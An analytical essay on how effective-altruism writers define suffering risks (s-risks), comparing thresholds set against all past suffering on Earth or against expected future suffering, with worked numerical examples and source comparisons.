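# Definitions and size thresholds for suffering risks

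## What a suffering risk is and what its definition must settle

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on an enormous scale. The standard examples are set in the far future, such as colonists taking wild animals to other planets or computers running huge numbers of simulated minds that can feel pain. Most of the people who write about s-risks come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. They disagree about how much suffering a risk must involve to count as an s-risk, and about what that amount should be compared with.

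In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel introduced newcomers at a 2017 conference in Boston to suffering risks through an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. In the story, people can copy a human mind into a computer, and the copy (an "upload") still thinks and feels. Matt's job is to get uploads to run their owners' smart homes. When an upload named Greta refuses, he speeds up her time so that she experiences many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

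Two features of the story matter for the rest of Daniel's talk. Greta is an artificial mind that can suffer, and Matt bears her no malice; he only wants her to comply. Yet the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), the written version of the talk, says the story "wasn't an s-risk". Daniel gives no explicit reason, but his use of the example makes it fairly clear that one mind confined for some months is too little suffering to count. To turn Greta's confinement into an s-risk, he multiplies it by many orders of magnitude, for instance by imagining a very large population of uploads in her position. In the spoken version, the confinement also lasts for the rest of her life, and the other uploads live all across the universe.

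### Scope and severity

Daniel borrows a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to say what has to grow. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member would fare. Probability was a third variable that can be added to the grid. A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* renamed intensity "severity" and divided the scales more finely. Scope now runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Losing a hair is personal and imperceptible, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks, which threaten to end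 Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently wreck its prospects, are those that are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

The scope and severity axes each have one more label, in brackets. A risk of "cosmic" scope would also destroy the potential to produce intelligent or self-aware beings in the part of the universe we could ever affect. "Hellish" severity covers states much worse than death, and Bostrom mentions horrible incurable diseases. He put both ideas in a footnote and did not explore them. Daniel places s-risks in both categories, saying they have the worst possible scope and severity.

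His own comparisons are milder than "worst possible" suggests. He thinks the life of a chicken in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring the chicken into existence, and he describes s-risks as about that severe but far greater in scope. But a lifetime of torture, which he also mentions, is presumably worse. So it seems better to read the severity condition as a minimum, met by lives that are worse than no life at all. On that reading, s-risks differ from today's horrors almost entirely in scope.

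A grid sorts risks without giving a cutoff, so Daniel adds a comparison. He defines an s-risk as one where an adverse outcome would bring about severe suffering on a cosmic scale, which the Foundational Research Institute's written version describes as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel notes that exceeding this cutoff does not make a risk the best one to work on, because that also depends on how probable the risk is, how easily anyone could reduce it and how many people already work on it.

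The grid also has no axis for time, which matters in Greta's case. Suppose Matt's "few seconds" are five and her "many months" are six. Then she lives about three million times faster than he does, and if he forgot about her for a year, she would spend about three million years alone. The scope of her suffering would still be personal. Whether it is comparable to the suffering of a galaxy full of uploads depends on whether a definition measures the total amount of suffering or the number of sufferers.

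### Where the term came from

The idea predates the talk, appearing in Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). Tomasik asked whether space colonisation would raise or lower total suffering, and gave a probability of about 70 per cent that it would raise it. He counted only suffering, not happiness. His scenarios include the spread of wild animals to new planets, simulations detailed enough to be sentient, and "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger computation that are enough like the pain programs in our own brains that we would say they suffer.

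Tomasik uses the word "astronomical" in his title but sets no threshold in the essay. He doesn't need one, because he asks whether a total goes up or down, which he can answer without deciding how large a change must be to deserve a special name.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made suffering risks a separate category in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk (the later name of Daniel's institute). They objected that Bostrom's notion of existential risk groups extinction with futures full of suffering. A separate category needed a threshold for what belongs in it. The essay first used the comparison with Earth's past that Daniel repeated, but its current text uses expected future suffering instead. A footnote credits Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" for these risks. The term also reached an academic journal, *Informatica*,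 in 2017, with Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Its abstract describes s-risks as risks of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", which leaves open what the suffering must exceed.

### What a size definition has to settle

Suffering varies in intensity, duration and the number of beings who undergo it. The simplest total multiplies intensity by duration for each being and adds the results. For example, a trillion beings with a mild ache for a year and a billion beings in agony for a year give equal totals if agony counts a thousand times as much as a mild ache. If agony counts a million times as much, its total is a thousand times larger. If only intense suffering qualifies, the trillion aches contribute nothing. Measurement alone cannot settle how much weight agony should get, because that is partly a moral judgement.

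Existing definitions differ on what kind of suffering counts, though people often treat them as interchangeable. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* requires the suffering to be intense. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* specifies "intense involuntary suffering", which excludes pain that people choose, such as a marathon runner's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current definition doesn't require the suffering to be intense or involuntary. Its worked example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings, and it doesn't specify how unhappy they are or for how long.

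The definition must also set a benchmark for judging how large an event's suffering is. S is the suffering the event would add if it occurred, H is all suffering on Earth so far, including that of animals, and F is expected action-relevant future suffering. The terms "expected" and "action-relevant" both need explaining.

"Expected" has its technical sense. The expected value of a quantity is its average over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. Some sums of Tomasik's make a good example. Suppose humanity stays on Earth, and there is a 60 per cent chance that aliens later colonise our region of space and cause one unit of suffering. Otherwise nobody comes and there is none. The expected suffering is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 units, although the actual result will be either one unit or zero. Now suppose that human colonists would keep the aliens out and cause 0.5 units for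 certain. They would be responsible for a great deal of suffering and still leave the universe with 0.1 units less, in expectation, than if they had stayed at home. (Tomasik doubts that the colonists would stay humane. If there is an even chance that something as callous as the aliens takes over the colonisation, the human figure rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units, and staying at home is better again.)

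The example also shows why the word "add" matters in the definition of S. The amount an event adds is the difference between the future with it and the future without it, so stating S requires some view of what would have happened otherwise.

Unlikely extremes can account for most of an expected value. If there is a 99 per cent chance of one unit of suffering and a 1 per cent chance of a thousand units, the expected amount is about eleven units. Bostrom uses the same arithmetic to argue for reducing existential risk. If at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. F is also an expected value, so it may be much larger than the most likely amount of suffering.

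"Action-relevant" narrows F to suffering that Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control over. The Center on Long-Term Risk added this restriction because suffering we cannot influence, such as in distant parts of the universe, might dwarf the suffering we can. Without the restriction, a catastrophe that filled our galaxy might look negligible.

The definitions also don't give a number for how large S must be relative to H or F. "Vastly exceeding" H means that S must be larger than H by some factor well above one, while "significant" relative to F could mean a fraction of F, perhaps a small one. Small changes of wording also change the threshold. In the transcript of his talk, Daniel speaks of suffering "exceeding" the total on Earth so far, without "vastly". An event with S equal to twice H would meet that definition but, on any natural reading, would not meet the written one,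 which includes "vastly".

Finally, a definition must settle whether to judge the suffering that a single event contributes or the outcome as a whole. If a thousand colonised planets each independently adopted a practice that caused a hundredth as much suffering as H, no single adoption would come close to an Earth-history cutoff, but together they would cause ten times H. Whether an s-risk has occurred then depends on what counts as one event, and people define events broadly when it suits their argument. DiGiovanni calls the rise of factory farming one discrete event that plausibly caused a large fraction of all historical suffering on Earth. That seems reasonable, but it took decades and a vast number of separate decisions, while the number of land animals that people killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year after 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020.

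Whether a definition considers only the added suffering or the whole future also matters when the added suffering is immense but most beings are happy. In the head-count example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, 10²⁵ unhappy beings appear in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones, which is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The Center counts this case as an s-risk.

Four definitions are in use, and they differ mainly in their benchmark. The Earth-history definition requires suffering that vastly exceeds H. The expected-suffering definition requires suffering that is significant relative to F. The future-size definition requires suffering that is a large share of everything the future contains, and DiGiovanni comes close to this with the phrase "significant relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole". The net-value definition requires enough suffering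 to make the future as a whole bad, or worse than extinction. In the forum thread *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks*, one participant decided that they had wasted time working out whether a case met the usual definitions when they could have been describing the case itself.

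## Measuring against all suffering on Earth so far

The oldest of the four definitions, given by Althaus and Gloor in 2016, describes s-risks as events that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, "vastly exceeding" all suffering on Earth so far. If S is the suffering an event would add and H is Earth's total to date, the condition is S ≥ k × H, where k is the unspecified factor implied by "vastly".

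This wording had already spread when their institute switched to a definition based on expected future suffering. The Foundational Research Institute's written version of Daniel's talk now has the newer definition at the top of the page and the older one in the body. Sotala and Gloor kept the comparison with Earth's past and counted suffering from atrocities, abuses and natural causes. So H includes suffering from disease and hunger as well as from human cruelty. In *'S-risks'* (2022), a problem profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton writes of "something causing vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far".

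Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, wrote a book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, Baumann defines an s-risk as the risk of a future with "astronomical amounts of total suffering", on an unprecedented scale. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, he more loosely describes suffering that vastly exceeds "everything that has existed so far". Taken literally, that would include any suffering on other planets, which he presumably didn't intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI risks, write "all suffering in human history" where the others write "on Earth".

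| Source | Kind of suffering | Size | Benchmark | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor, 2016 text | any | astronomical, vastly exceeding | Earth so far | events |
| Sotala and Gloor | severe | astronomical, vastly exceeding | Earth so far | an adverse outcome |
| Foundational Research Institute (Daniel's talk) | severe | cosmic, vastly exceeding | Earth so far | an adverse outcome |
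| LessWrong | intense, in the far future | astronomical, vastly exceeding | Earth so far | "creation" |
| Hilton | any | vastly more | Earth so far | "something" |
| Baumann's book, as reported by Rozas | any, added into a total | astronomical, unprecedented | the past, by implication | the future as a whole |
| Grey and Segerie | any | astronomical, "could vastly exceed" | human history | scenarios |

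### What the words add

The word "vastly" excludes the case where wildlife carries on as it has. Animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years, and the planet may stay habitable for about as long again. If wild animals kept suffering at the historical average rate, they would add roughly as much suffering as there has been so far. That would be right at the threshold if a suffering risk only had to exceed the past total, even though nobody would have done anything unusual. "Vastly" also leaves a margin for error, since we don't know how large the past total is. Some popular summaries say "much more" instead, which leaves a smaller margin.

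"Astronomical" and "cosmic" are harder to justify as separate conditions, because both seem better read as describing an amount, in which case they mostly repeat "vastly exceeding". They could also be read as describing place, and Daniel does speak of threats to all sentient life in the universe. But according to Baumann, in Rozas's account, suffering could reach astronomical amounts if people settled the galaxy or if they found it cheap to create artificial minds in enormous numbers, and the second could happen without anyone leaving Earth.

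"Severe" and "intense" describe each sufferer's condition rather than the total amount of suffering. Neither word appears in the older LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk*. A version in the LessWrong edit history counted a universe filled with "mildly unhappy experiences" as an s-risk, but editors later changed the phrase to "experiences of severe suffering". Without a severity condition, enough mild suffering always adds up to an s-risk. With one, only severe future suffering counts, while H still includes all the mild suffering in Earth's past. Comparing severe future suffering with only severe past suffering would lower the threshold somewhat.

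The wordings also differ on whether to judge a single event or the whole outcome. Suppose a new industry would add twice H to a future that will contain 50 times H whatever we do. On the 2016 wording, only the suffering the industry adds counts, and it falls short of the threshold. Baumann's wording counts all the suffering the future contains, so the future as a whole qualifies even though the industry contributes only a twenty-sixth of that suffering. Sotala, Gloor and Daniel take the phrase "adverse outcome" from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and it requires someone to judge whether an outcome is adverse.

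### Human history instead of Earth's history

Grey and Segerie's "human history" can mean the suffering of humans, or the suffering of all creatures during the time humans have existed. Even the second reading covers less than a thousandth of the time that animals have been around, because our species is about 300,000 years old.

On the first reading, the threshold is very low. Demographers usually estimate that a little over 100 billion people have ever been born. If there were 110 billion and they lived for 30 years on average, they lived about 3.3 trillion years in total. A population of eight billion, about today's size, lives that many years in about four centuries. So if the population stays at that size and lives become neither better nor worse, humanity will add a hundred times the suffering of all past humans just by surviving on Earth for about 41,000 years.

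One of Baumann's examples on the Future of Life Institute podcast gets a different answer depending on the benchmark. He imagines a future Hitler who sets up a permanent totalitarian regime over the whole Earth. If it ruled ten billion people for 100,000 years, they would live through 10¹⁵ years of it, about 300 times as many as all humans so far. That is vast by the standard of human history. Against H, which includes hundreds of millions of years of animal life, it might not even come close, unless animal suffering counts for very little. So one of the most intuitive examples of an s-risk may fail the definition that Baumann himself uses. (He adds that the regime might have advanced technology, and Hilton notes that researchers often worry about worse outcomes, such as a dictatorship that can settle space.)

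Grey and Segerie probably did not intend the change to alter the meaning. They later describe futures with trillions of sentient beings, and they cite Althaus and Gloor's essay. But their paper is a textbook chapter, and a student who applied its wording literally would classify an unremarkable human future as an s-risk. In the same passage, they also write of "orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today". If they mean the suffering occurring at any one time, this is another, even lower benchmark.

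### The case for a benchmark in the past

H has the advantage of not depending on anyone's forecast. If an event would add a thousand times H, an optimist who expects hardly any suffering in the rest of the future and a pessimist who expects a billion times H can agree that the event would be an s-risk. The classification also stays the same if someone eliminates a different risk next year, or if a new argument makes everyone more pessimistic. A benchmark based on expected suffering would change in both cases.

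Because "so far" moves with the date, a regime that lasted long enough would eventually have its own earlier victims counted in H. Fixing H at the moment before the event begins easily solves this. H is also unknown, and estimates of it depend heavily on which animals can suffer and how much. This may not matter for the largest scenarios. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and with numbers like that an event can exceed H on almost any estimate. The uncertainty does matter for scenarios confined to one planet, such as the global dictatorship.

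A second advantage is that the definition needs no exchange rate between suffering and happiness. The Foundational Research Institute gives the example of a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Some people would think the happiness outweighs the suffering and say humanity had reached its full potential, while others would call it a disaster. Both groups can agree that this universe contains vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far.

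This is useful for the cooperation Sotala and Gloor want. They expect a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically, to accept astronomical suffering if it were the only way to bring about even more happiness. People who give priority to relieving suffering might refuse. Sotala and Gloor suggest that the two camps look for work that reduces one of the two risks, extinction or astronomical suffering, without raising the other. To do that, the camps need to agree on which outcomes count as s-risks. If the definition included an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, each camp would have its own list.

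The comparison is also easy to explain, which must be part of why it has lasted. Most people have some idea of the wars, plagues and famines of the past, and can imagine something much larger. Baumann thinks the exact amount of suffering is "not so important" because the kind of future he means should be clear enough.

Rozas finds Baumann's definition too restrictive. Under it, the rise of industrial animal farming was not an s-risk that came true, because the suffering was not astronomical. Rozas would prefer to call any possible future with "substantial amounts of suffering" an s-risk. He also argues that some people refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous harms dominate their decisions, and a lower threshold would let them work on smaller, likelier s-risks.

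A defender of the definition might doubt that this succeeds, because those people can work on smaller risks whatever anyone calls them. "Substantial" would also include an ordinary famine, and then "suffering risk" would no longer pick out anything that "humanitarian disaster" doesn't. Leaving factory farming out of the category does not imply that it is unimportant.

### Duplicate Earths

While the older definition was still in place, a commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda raised a more awkward case. The commenter imagined the future predicted by science fiction writers of the 1950s, in which a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and turns each into something like a copy of Earth. If there are vastly more planets, each with about as much suffering as modern Earth, this seems to be an s-risk. The commenter thought such a future would fall far short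 of what is possible, but was not convinced that it would fail to be "ok" under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Suppose that Earth would need 500 million years at its present rate of suffering to produce H, and that "vastly" means a hundredfold. The copies of Earth would then have to accumulate 50 billion planet-years to reach the threshold. A billion planets would do this in 50 years, a million in 50,000 years, and ten in five billion years, which is longer than Earth has existed. A small settlement of nearby stars could therefore last a very long time without becoming an s-risk, while a galaxy-wide settlement would become one within a lifetime, even though life on each planet would be the same.

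One reply is that duplicate Earths should count as an s-risk. Baumann makes a similar argument on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He says s-risks needn't be exotic, and that if humanity spread into space and continued its present forms of suffering, such as the exploitation of animals, that would be an s-risk on a large enough scale. We are used to Earth as it is, but that is poor evidence that it is acceptable. The commenter partly agrees, saying it wouldn't be outlandish to put a future of duplicate Earths below the "ok" bar, depending on how bad life on Earth is now.

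One way to test the reply is to imagine planets with no factory farms or wildlife, only people living about as well as people in a comfortable country do today. They still have cancer, depression and bereavement. Each planet now adds perhaps a ten-thousandth as much suffering, so a billion planets would still pass the threshold, but in 500,000 years instead of 50. Baumann's point about animals doesn't help here, so someone who gives the reply has to say that a galaxy of such planets is an s-risk too. Some will say so, and Tomasik, who counts only suffering, would at least agree that the total had gone up. But I suspect that most people who accept the first case do so because of the animals, and would hesitate over the second.

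The reply could be weakened to the claim that "s-risk" is only a label for size. A large earthquake is still large if it strikes an empty desert, and a future could contain an s-risk and still be good overall. This seems consistent, and it fits the fact that almost everyone would prefer the same galaxy without the cancer. However, it makes the term much less useful for deciding what to do. If ordinary successful settlement is an s-risk, then almost anything that helps humanity survive and spread also makes an s-risk more likely. Sotala and Gloor hoped everybody could support interventions that lower either extinction risk or s-risk without raising the other, but few interventions would then qualify, and preventing a pandemic might no longer be one of them. The commenter had asked for this kind of guidance because they were unsure how much a concern with s-risks should change the research.

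### Small flaws in a vast future

Duplicate Earths have the same proportion of suffering as our own, but a vast future can pass the threshold with a far smaller proportion. Sotala and Gloor say that if even a small fraction of future lives were hellish, the suffering would vastly exceed everything in Earth's history. This is a reason to worry, as they suggest, but it also means that the threshold does little to distinguish one large future from another.

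By their own figures, the fraction could be very small. They mention 10²⁵ minds per star and the possibility of settling tens of millions of galaxies. Ten million galaxies with 100 billion stars each, all fully used, would support 10⁴³ minds. Even if H equaled the suffering of 10³⁰ minds in hellish lives, about ten billion billion times the number of humans ever born, and "vastly" meant a thousandfold, the future would contain an s-risk if one mind in ten billion had a hellish life. On Earth today, that rate would amount to less than one person.

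No society has come close to so low a rate, so it is hard to describe a future of this size, run by anything like present-day people, that would not contain an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay compares working against extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. Only a tiny portion of the very best futures would count as utopias on almost any moral view, and the better ones may still contain some serious suffering alongside vast happiness. With H as the benchmark, most of these better futures would also be s-risks.

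One can accept this, since on the figures above 10³³ minds would be in hellish conditions, and the happiness of the others is no comfort to them. But people usually use "s-risk" to mean something worse. LessWrong gives the example of an AI that fills the universe with severe suffering, and adds that arguably all s-risks are "hyperexistential", meaning fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. This description fits the example much better than the definition on the same page, which a mostly happy universe could satisfy.

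The gap affects claims about probability. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Hilton guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but he is referring to outcomes worse than extinction. He thinks it quite possible that the future will contain vastly more suffering than Earth has so far, simply because there may be many more individuals living a variety of lives. Daniel's definition uses this lower threshold, so they could both be right. A probability is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold it refers to, and this includes the one in a thousand that Baumann, according to Rozas, treats as a minimum.

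Sotala and Gloor address part of this problem by dividing the outcomes into categories. They call an outcome an "astronomical suffering outcome" if the suffering of a fraction of the population far exceeds all suffering in Earth's history. Separate categories cover outcomes where unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, either at some time or over all time. H is then only the minimum size for a risk to be discussed. This works as long as nobody combines the probability of one category with the severity of another. Astronomical suffering outcomes are the easiest to reach, but the case for calling a future worse than extinction is strongest when unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all time.

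Another possible reply to the objection relies on the word "adverse". If an s-risk requires an adverse outcome, one could argue that a flourishing galaxy with one miserable mind in ten billion doesn't qualify, however many miserable minds it contains, because the outcome isn't adverse. This would probably exclude the comfortable duplicate Earths too. But people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture would call the same galaxy adverse. Settling the disagreement would require weighing happiness against suffering, which the comparison with Earth's past was meant to avoid.

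## Measuring against the suffering we expect in the future

In late November 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent organisation of Daniel's institute, set up a fund for reducing s-risks from artificial intelligence. Its announcement, *Launching the EAF Fund*, at first described the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)". A commenter objected that the institute's own example of an s-risk was an event leading to a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The commenter thought such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" and asked whether the people running the fund regarded human extinction as benign by comparison.

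One of the fund's managers replied that they would stop equating s-risks with worst cases. The manager personally held the view on extinction that worried the commenter, while a colleague thought the mixed future vastly better. Neither opinion would affect grants, because the fund wanted to avoid actions that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others.

The manager also said that similar feedback had already made them think about changing the definition, and suggested that "s-risk" might cover only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most expected future suffering. If 97 of 100 equally likely futures contain one unit of suffering and three contain a thousand, F is about 31 units. The three worst futures account for about 97 per cent of it, so they would be the s-risks. If the amounts instead range evenly from 20 to 40 units, F is about the same, but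 the three worst futures account for only 4 per cent. There would then be no s-risks, even if one unit were a vast amount of suffering, because no small group of futures accounts for most of the total. The manager was assuming a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme futures do account for most of it.

The definition that the Center on Long-Term Risk eventually adopted requires suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. It doesn't mention percentages of scenarios.

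### When the definition changed

The Center's essay contains the new wording and is marked "Last edited: August 2019", but the change seems to have come later. MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, recorded that the institute repeated the old definition in December 2019 and warned that it "may be updated in the near future". A comment under the fund's announcement begins "We at CLR are now using a different definition". The name CLR suggests that the comment was written after the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020, when the foundation still only intended to find a new name.

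The most direct evidence is a comment Gloor left under MichaelA's article in September 2022. He called the article's definition outdated, then noticed the article was two years old and added that it hadn't been outdated when MichaelA wrote it. If he remembered correctly, the definition changed between 15 July 2020 and 12 September 2022.

August 2019 is probably the date of an earlier revision. The essay calls the institute the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name it didn't yet have that summer, so somebody has edited the page since without changing the date. The institute was revising related pages around August 2019, and a note in the Foundational Research Institute's version of Daniel's talk dates one passage to June 2019.

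Anyone who dates the new wording by its citations will get the wrong year. Baumann (2017) quotes it in *S-risk FAQ*, a page first published that year, and DiGiovanni credits it to Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay, which originally used the Earth-history definition. The two wordings on Daniel's page can mislead readers more seriously. When he claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, he meant suffering that vastly exceeds H. A reader who starts from the newer definition at the top of the page will think he meant suffering that is significant relative to F, which could have a very different probability.

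### What the new benchmark is for

Gloor's 2022 comment also explains why the institute changed its definition. Under the old one, a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then" could count as an s-risk, and the label suggests that somebody ought to prevent that entire future. Nobody at the institute meant this, but readers had been telling them for years that it was off-putting. Gloor also worried that if people call something an s-risk when even a person strongly focused on suffering wouldn't work on it, others may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant. With F as the benchmark, he thought, s-risks are "unlikely to be a rounding error" on most views that give weight to the long-term future, except perhaps for someone who would accept a dystopia in exchange for an equally large utopia.

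Suppose, for example, that all the headaches in the galaxy add up to one unit of suffering, and that there is also a 1 per cent chance of a dystopia with a million units. F is then about 10,000 units, so the dystopia is a hundred times F and the headaches are a ten-thousandth of F. Lowering the chance of the dystopia by a thousandth of a percentage point would prevent ten units in expectation, ten times as much as abolishing the headaches.

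The headaches stop counting as an s-risk only because something much worse is possible. If the dystopia were impossible and the headaches were the only future suffering, they would make up all of F, and the utopia would again contain an s-risk. Someone who wants the term to reflect priorities can accept this, since headaches would then be the largest source of suffering left to reduce, but calling them an s-risk would sound as odd as before.

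The Center's own example has a similar problem. A future with room for 10³⁵ happy beings presumably also has room for 10³⁵ unhappy ones. A one-in-a-million chance of that would add 10²⁹ unhappy beings to F, ten thousand times the 10²⁵ in the example. For the 10²⁵ to be even 1 per cent of F, the chance of the larger disaster would have to be below about one in a hundred million. The current essay still presents the case as an s-risk but describes it differently. In the 2018 version, the event led to the whole future, happy beings included, whereas now it creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that "already contains" the happy ones. The new description makes it clearer what the event adds, but 10²⁵ is still just as small relative to F.

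Another commenter in the 2018 discussion thought that 10²⁵ unhappy individuals did sound like an s-risk, and that we should worry about such outcomes even in a universe that is good overall. The fund manager agreed that addressing them would be fine if the intervention was targeted. If a problem makes a small part of an otherwise happy population suffer, almost every moral view favours solving it, but very few favour doing so by getting rid of the whole future. However, we have only crude ways of affecting the far future. The manager thought that deliberately trading s-risks for extinction could be justified only for futures that are uncontroversially terrible or that contain most of what suffering-focused people want to avoid. A future with ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one probably isn't among them.

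Elsewhere Gloor requires the suffering to be both astronomical in scope, for example by exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far, and significant compared with other sources of expected future suffering. This makes H a minimum again. The minimum would matter if we expected the future to be short. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to end all life on Earth in ten years, before anyone could settle elsewhere. F would shrink to about ten years of suffering, and a bad epidemic among farm animals might be a noticeable fraction of it. Without the minimum, that epidemic would be a suffering risk. The Center may have included the word "cosmically" to exclude such cases, but the explanation that follows covers only "significant".

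Gloor defines s-risks by comparison with F so that, "assuming sufficient tractability", they are always a top priority for people who care about the long-term future and mainly about suffering. He is also thinking of a movement that divides its effort among its members' moral views, with people working on whatever they are comparatively good at. If "s-risk" covers only risks that are priorities on one of those views, members who don't share that view still have a reason to take the term seriously.

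### Whose control makes suffering action-relevant

The Center restricted F to action-relevant suffering so that suffering we can't affect doesn't determine what counts as an s-risk. Suppose civilisations far beyond our reach will contain 10⁴⁰ units of suffering whatever happens on Earth, and the worst catastrophe humanity could plausibly cause would add 10³³. If F included all future suffering in the universe, the catastrophe would be about one ten-millionth of F. It would be insignificant, and so would everything else that anyone here could do or prevent. A convincing argument that distant aliens are common could then mean that nothing on Earth counted as an s-risk.

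Some alien suffering would still count. MichaelA mentions the speculative possibility that vast numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere and that humans could help them. In that case, human extinction could be a suffering catastrophe even though it would create no new suffering. S would then be the suffering that our descendants would have relieved.

It is less clear whose influence counts. In a million years, an empire descended from us might control a thousand galaxies. Its rulers could choose to stop hurting the artificial minds that work for them, but nothing we do today would affect their choice. If F includes this suffering, which Earth-originating life controls but we don't, F may be so large that the risks we can do something about look small. If F excludes it, the benchmark depends on what people alive now can achieve. That would make tractability part of the definition, and Gloor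 deliberately keeps it out. So it seems better to include all suffering over which Earth-originating life may have some control, and to ask separately what we can do about it.

### Four readings of "significant"

As Daniel warned, a risk could be an s-risk under the old definition without being the best one to work on. Under the new definition, calling something an s-risk already implies part of the case for prioritizing it. It is unclear whether the new definition also takes probability into account, because people can compare an event with F in several ways.

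Under the fund's announcement a commenter distinguished three ways, and Gloor's explanations suggest a fourth. Let E be an event with probability p that adds S if it occurs, and let B be the expected suffering from all other causes. Then F = B + pS. (This assumes that B is the same whether or not E occurs. In Tomasik's example human colonists keep aliens out, so their arrival also changes the suffering from other causes, and S has to be the net difference.)

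| Reading | Question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rise | How far would E's occurrence raise expected suffering above its present level? | (1 − p)S with F |
| 2. Difference | How much more suffering is there if E occurs than if it doesn't? | S with F |
| 3. Other causes | How does the suffering E adds compare with what we expect from everything else? | S with B |
| 4. Share | How much of expected future suffering comes from E? | pS with F |

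On the rise reading, if E occurs, expected suffering goes from B + pS to B + S, an increase of (1 − p)S.

The commenter showed that the definition can't mean this. Suppose an event E has a probability of 99.9999999 per cent. Let S, the suffering it would cause, be 10³³, and let B, the suffering from everything else, be 10³⁰. Expected future suffering, F, already includes nearly all of S, so when E occurs F rises by only about 10²⁴, a billionth of its value. E would be a thousand times worse than everything else put together, yet it would not count as an s-risk because it was almost certain to happen, and it would count if it were sufficiently unlikely.

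On the difference reading, the same event has an S/F of about 1, so it qualifies. But F can't be smaller than pS, so S/F can't exceed 1/p. The suffering from a certain event can be at most F, from an event with an even chance at most twice F, and from one with a 1 in 1,000 chance at most a thousand times F. F therefore can't simply replace H in the old definition if the words "vastly exceeding" are kept. If S had to be at least a hundred times F, no event with a probability above 1 per cent would qualify, however much suffering it involved. So "significant" has to mean some fraction of F, or at most a small multiple of it.

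Comparing S with B removes the ceiling, and the commenter suggested that this may be more intuitive. The choice between the two readings matters little if the cutoff is a small fraction. With a cutoff of one tenth, the other-causes reading requires S ≥ 0.1B. The difference reading requires S ≥ 0.1(B + pS), or equivalently S ≥ 0.1B / (1 − 0.1p), which is only 0.111B even for an event that is certain to happen (p = 1). With a cutoff of one half, the same event needs S ≥ B on the difference reading but only S ≥ 0.5B on the other-causes reading.

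The share reading can give a very different answer because it multiplies S by p. Suppose an event would add a hundred times B but has a probability of one in a million. S/F is about 100, so the event easily passes on the difference reading, but its share of F is only about one ten-thousandth.

Gloor's explanations don't settle which reading to use. His joint test mentions "other sources of expected future suffering", which resembles the comparison with B. But he also says that the definition concerns the expected scope of suffering, meaning probability times severity, which is the share reading. The published wording is about events that "bring about" significant suffering. This most naturally describes what happens if the event occurs, so it fits the difference reading best.

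### Changing our minds about a different risk

The same commenter noticed that an event can stop being an s-risk because we learn something about an unrelated event. Suppose there are only two possible sources of suffering. E₁ has a probability of 0.1 and would add 10³⁰ units. E₂ has a probability of 0.001 and would add 10³³. The expected suffering is 10²⁹ from E₁ and 10³⁰ from E₂, so the total, F, is 1.1 × 10³⁰. If new arguments then persuade us that E₂ has a probability of 0.1, its contribution rises to 10³² and F rises about ninetyfold. E₁ would still add 10³⁰ units, but that amount falls from about 91% of F to about 1%.

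| Comparison for E₁ | E₂ has probability 0.001 | E₂ has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, (1 − p)S / F | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Difference, S / F | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Other causes, S / B | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share, pS / F | 0.09 | 0.001 |

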